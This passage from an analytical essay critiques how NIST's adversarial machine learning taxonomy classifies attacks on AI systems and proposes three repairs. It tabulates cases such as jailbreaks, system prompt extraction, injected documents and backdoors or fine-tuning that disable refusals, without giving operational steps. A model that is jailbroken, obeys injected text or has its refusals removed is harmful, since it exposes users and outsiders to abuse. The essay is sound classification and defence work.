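κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the analysts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that two analysts each label 80 of 100 attacks as misuse and the rest as something else. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If the analysts actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, so they have achieved only half of the possible improvement on chance.

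The evidence for NIST's category is less direct. The conflicting ratings in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study suggest that the triad alone does not produce consistent labels for jailbreaks. NIST's fourth goal should help with ordinary jailbreaks, since the taxonomy lists them as an example of that goal. The disputed cells in the table suggest that the fourth goal will help less with prompt extraction, planted text and split requests.

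Other taxonomies have explicit rules for such cases. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* assigns every attack only to its dominant mechanism, so that other people can reproduce the classification. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks by target and technique. Two of its targets are "safety bypass", where harmful output is enough for the attack to succeed, and "system hijacking", where the model has to take an action. A chatbot that writes malware for a user would be a case of safety bypass, and an agent tricked into running the malware would be a case of system hijacking.

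Rules of this kind reduce judgement calls but don't remove them. Of the 507 entries in the *Talk is (Not) Cheap* taxonomy, 333 took their technique directly from its structure, and the researchers had to assign the other 174, about a third, individually. Someone also has to decide which mechanism is dominant when a jailbreak combines role-play with an unusual encoding. Still, NIST could easily add a rule for which category takes priority when an attack meets the definitions of both integrity violation and misuse enablement.

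The category has not been stable under revision so far. Only three of the eight cases have the same entry under the 2024 and 2025 definitions: the two jailbreaks, which are clear under both, and prompt extraction, which is disputed under both. The two editions came out fourteen months apart, and NIST says it plans to update the taxonomy annually, so more changes are likely. The stability of the two jailbreaks counts somewhat in the category's favor, since it exists mainly to cover such cases. Integrity also changed between the editions, so revision alone doesn't show that a category is a patch.

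### Three repairs

One way to repair the scheme is to record which property each attack violates (integrity, availability, privacy or none) and whom it harms (the owner, a user, an outsider or nobody). No attack would then need a special category because of who its victim was.

Some published schemes separate the parts of a case in a similar way, though they don't use these two axes. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists eleven types of attack, links each technique to its impacts, such as leaked information or exhausted resources, and maps those impacts to the triad. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, describes a case by the system, the actor, the methods and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. The paper separates security impacts, such as stolen data, from what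 Microsoft calls responsible AI harms.

Another repair treats the attack as a chain in which the attacker violates integrity in order to misuse the model. Vassilev and colleagues apply a similar idea to privacy in NIST's taxonomy, where they note that extracting a model is often a step towards other attacks. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* generalises the idea by dividing seven attacker goals into "enablers", which give the attacker more leverage, and "outcomes", which do the damage. Gaining extra privileges is an enabler, and so is subverting integrity when it makes another goal possible. Applying this scheme to jailbreaks, with harm to outsiders as the last link, would be a small further step. MITRE ATLAS comes close by having separate entries for a jailbreak and for external harm.

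The third repair adds a real property, which one could call authorised use. A system has it if people can use the system only in ways its owner allows. This version passes the property test, and it applies to image classifiers as well as chatbots. The nearest published basis is probably Siva Kumar and colleagues' definitions, which all refer to authorised parties. But those definitions cover who may access or modify a system, not what someone with access may do with it. Under them, reprogramming a classifier is therefore not an access violation, though it would violate authorised use.

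*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes a different standard, that an attack matters because it violates the operational objectives of the whole system. The paper criticises adversarial machine learning for often looking only at the model or the process that produced it. The proposed standard would cover a jailbreak if withholding certain content is one of the system's objectives, so it is closer to the broad reading of integrity than to authorised use.

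Here is how the three repairs handle the same eight cases, again as an analysis.

| Case | Two axes: property and party harmed | Chain: means, then end | Authorised use violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for weapons instructions | Integrity; outsiders | Integrity violation, then misuse | Yes |
| Jailbreak for abusive text | Integrity; an outsider | Integrity violation, then misuse | Yes |
| System prompt extraction | Privacy; the owner | Privacy compromise, perhaps then a jailbreak | Yes, as well as privacy |
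| Injected document | Integrity; the user | Integrity violation, then deception | Yes, as well as integrity |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Integrity, if the developer's rules still apply; outsiders | Integrity violation, then misuse | If the licence forbids it |
| Backdoor that disables refusals | Integrity; outsiders | Integrity violation, then misuse, perhaps by someone else | Yes, as well as integrity |
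| Model with no safeguards | None; outsiders | Misuse with no violation before it | Only if written rules count |
| Individually permitted answers | None, or privacy on a broad reading; outsiders | Misuse, usually with no violation before it | Only if written rules count |

Authorised use is the neatest addition in theory, but it overlaps most with the older goals. An owner doesn't authorise anyone to steal a prompt or plant a backdoor, so nearly every attack would violate the new property. The owner must also decide whether written rules count. If only technical restrictions count, the property is close to NIST's 2025 definition with a better name. If the terms of service count too, it covers a fraudster who uses an unrestricted model, but also a customer who lends a colleague a password.

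The chain describes the serious cases well. It explains how an attack can break a safeguard today and hurt somebody months later, and it lets different teams deal with each part. It works less well when a part is missing. A novelist who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a threatening letter for a crime story breaks a safeguard but harms nobody. In the last two cases in the table, the harm usually happens without an earlier violation. The developer may also see only the jailbreak and never learn what followed.

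The two axes work better when a case lacks a violation or a harmed party, because "none" and "nobody" are allowed entries. The novelist's case is recorded as an integrity violation that harms nobody. A Grok image made with a plain request is recorded as no violation but harm to an outsider, so it is included even though the user didn't attack the system. This repair still requires the broad reading of integrity, and it doesn't determine whose rules apply to a downloaded model. At the time of the attack, an analyst can often only guess who will be harmed, and so would have to record who is at risk instead of who has suffered.

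The two axes would also be easy to adopt, because NIST could keep its existing index codes and add one field for the party at risk.
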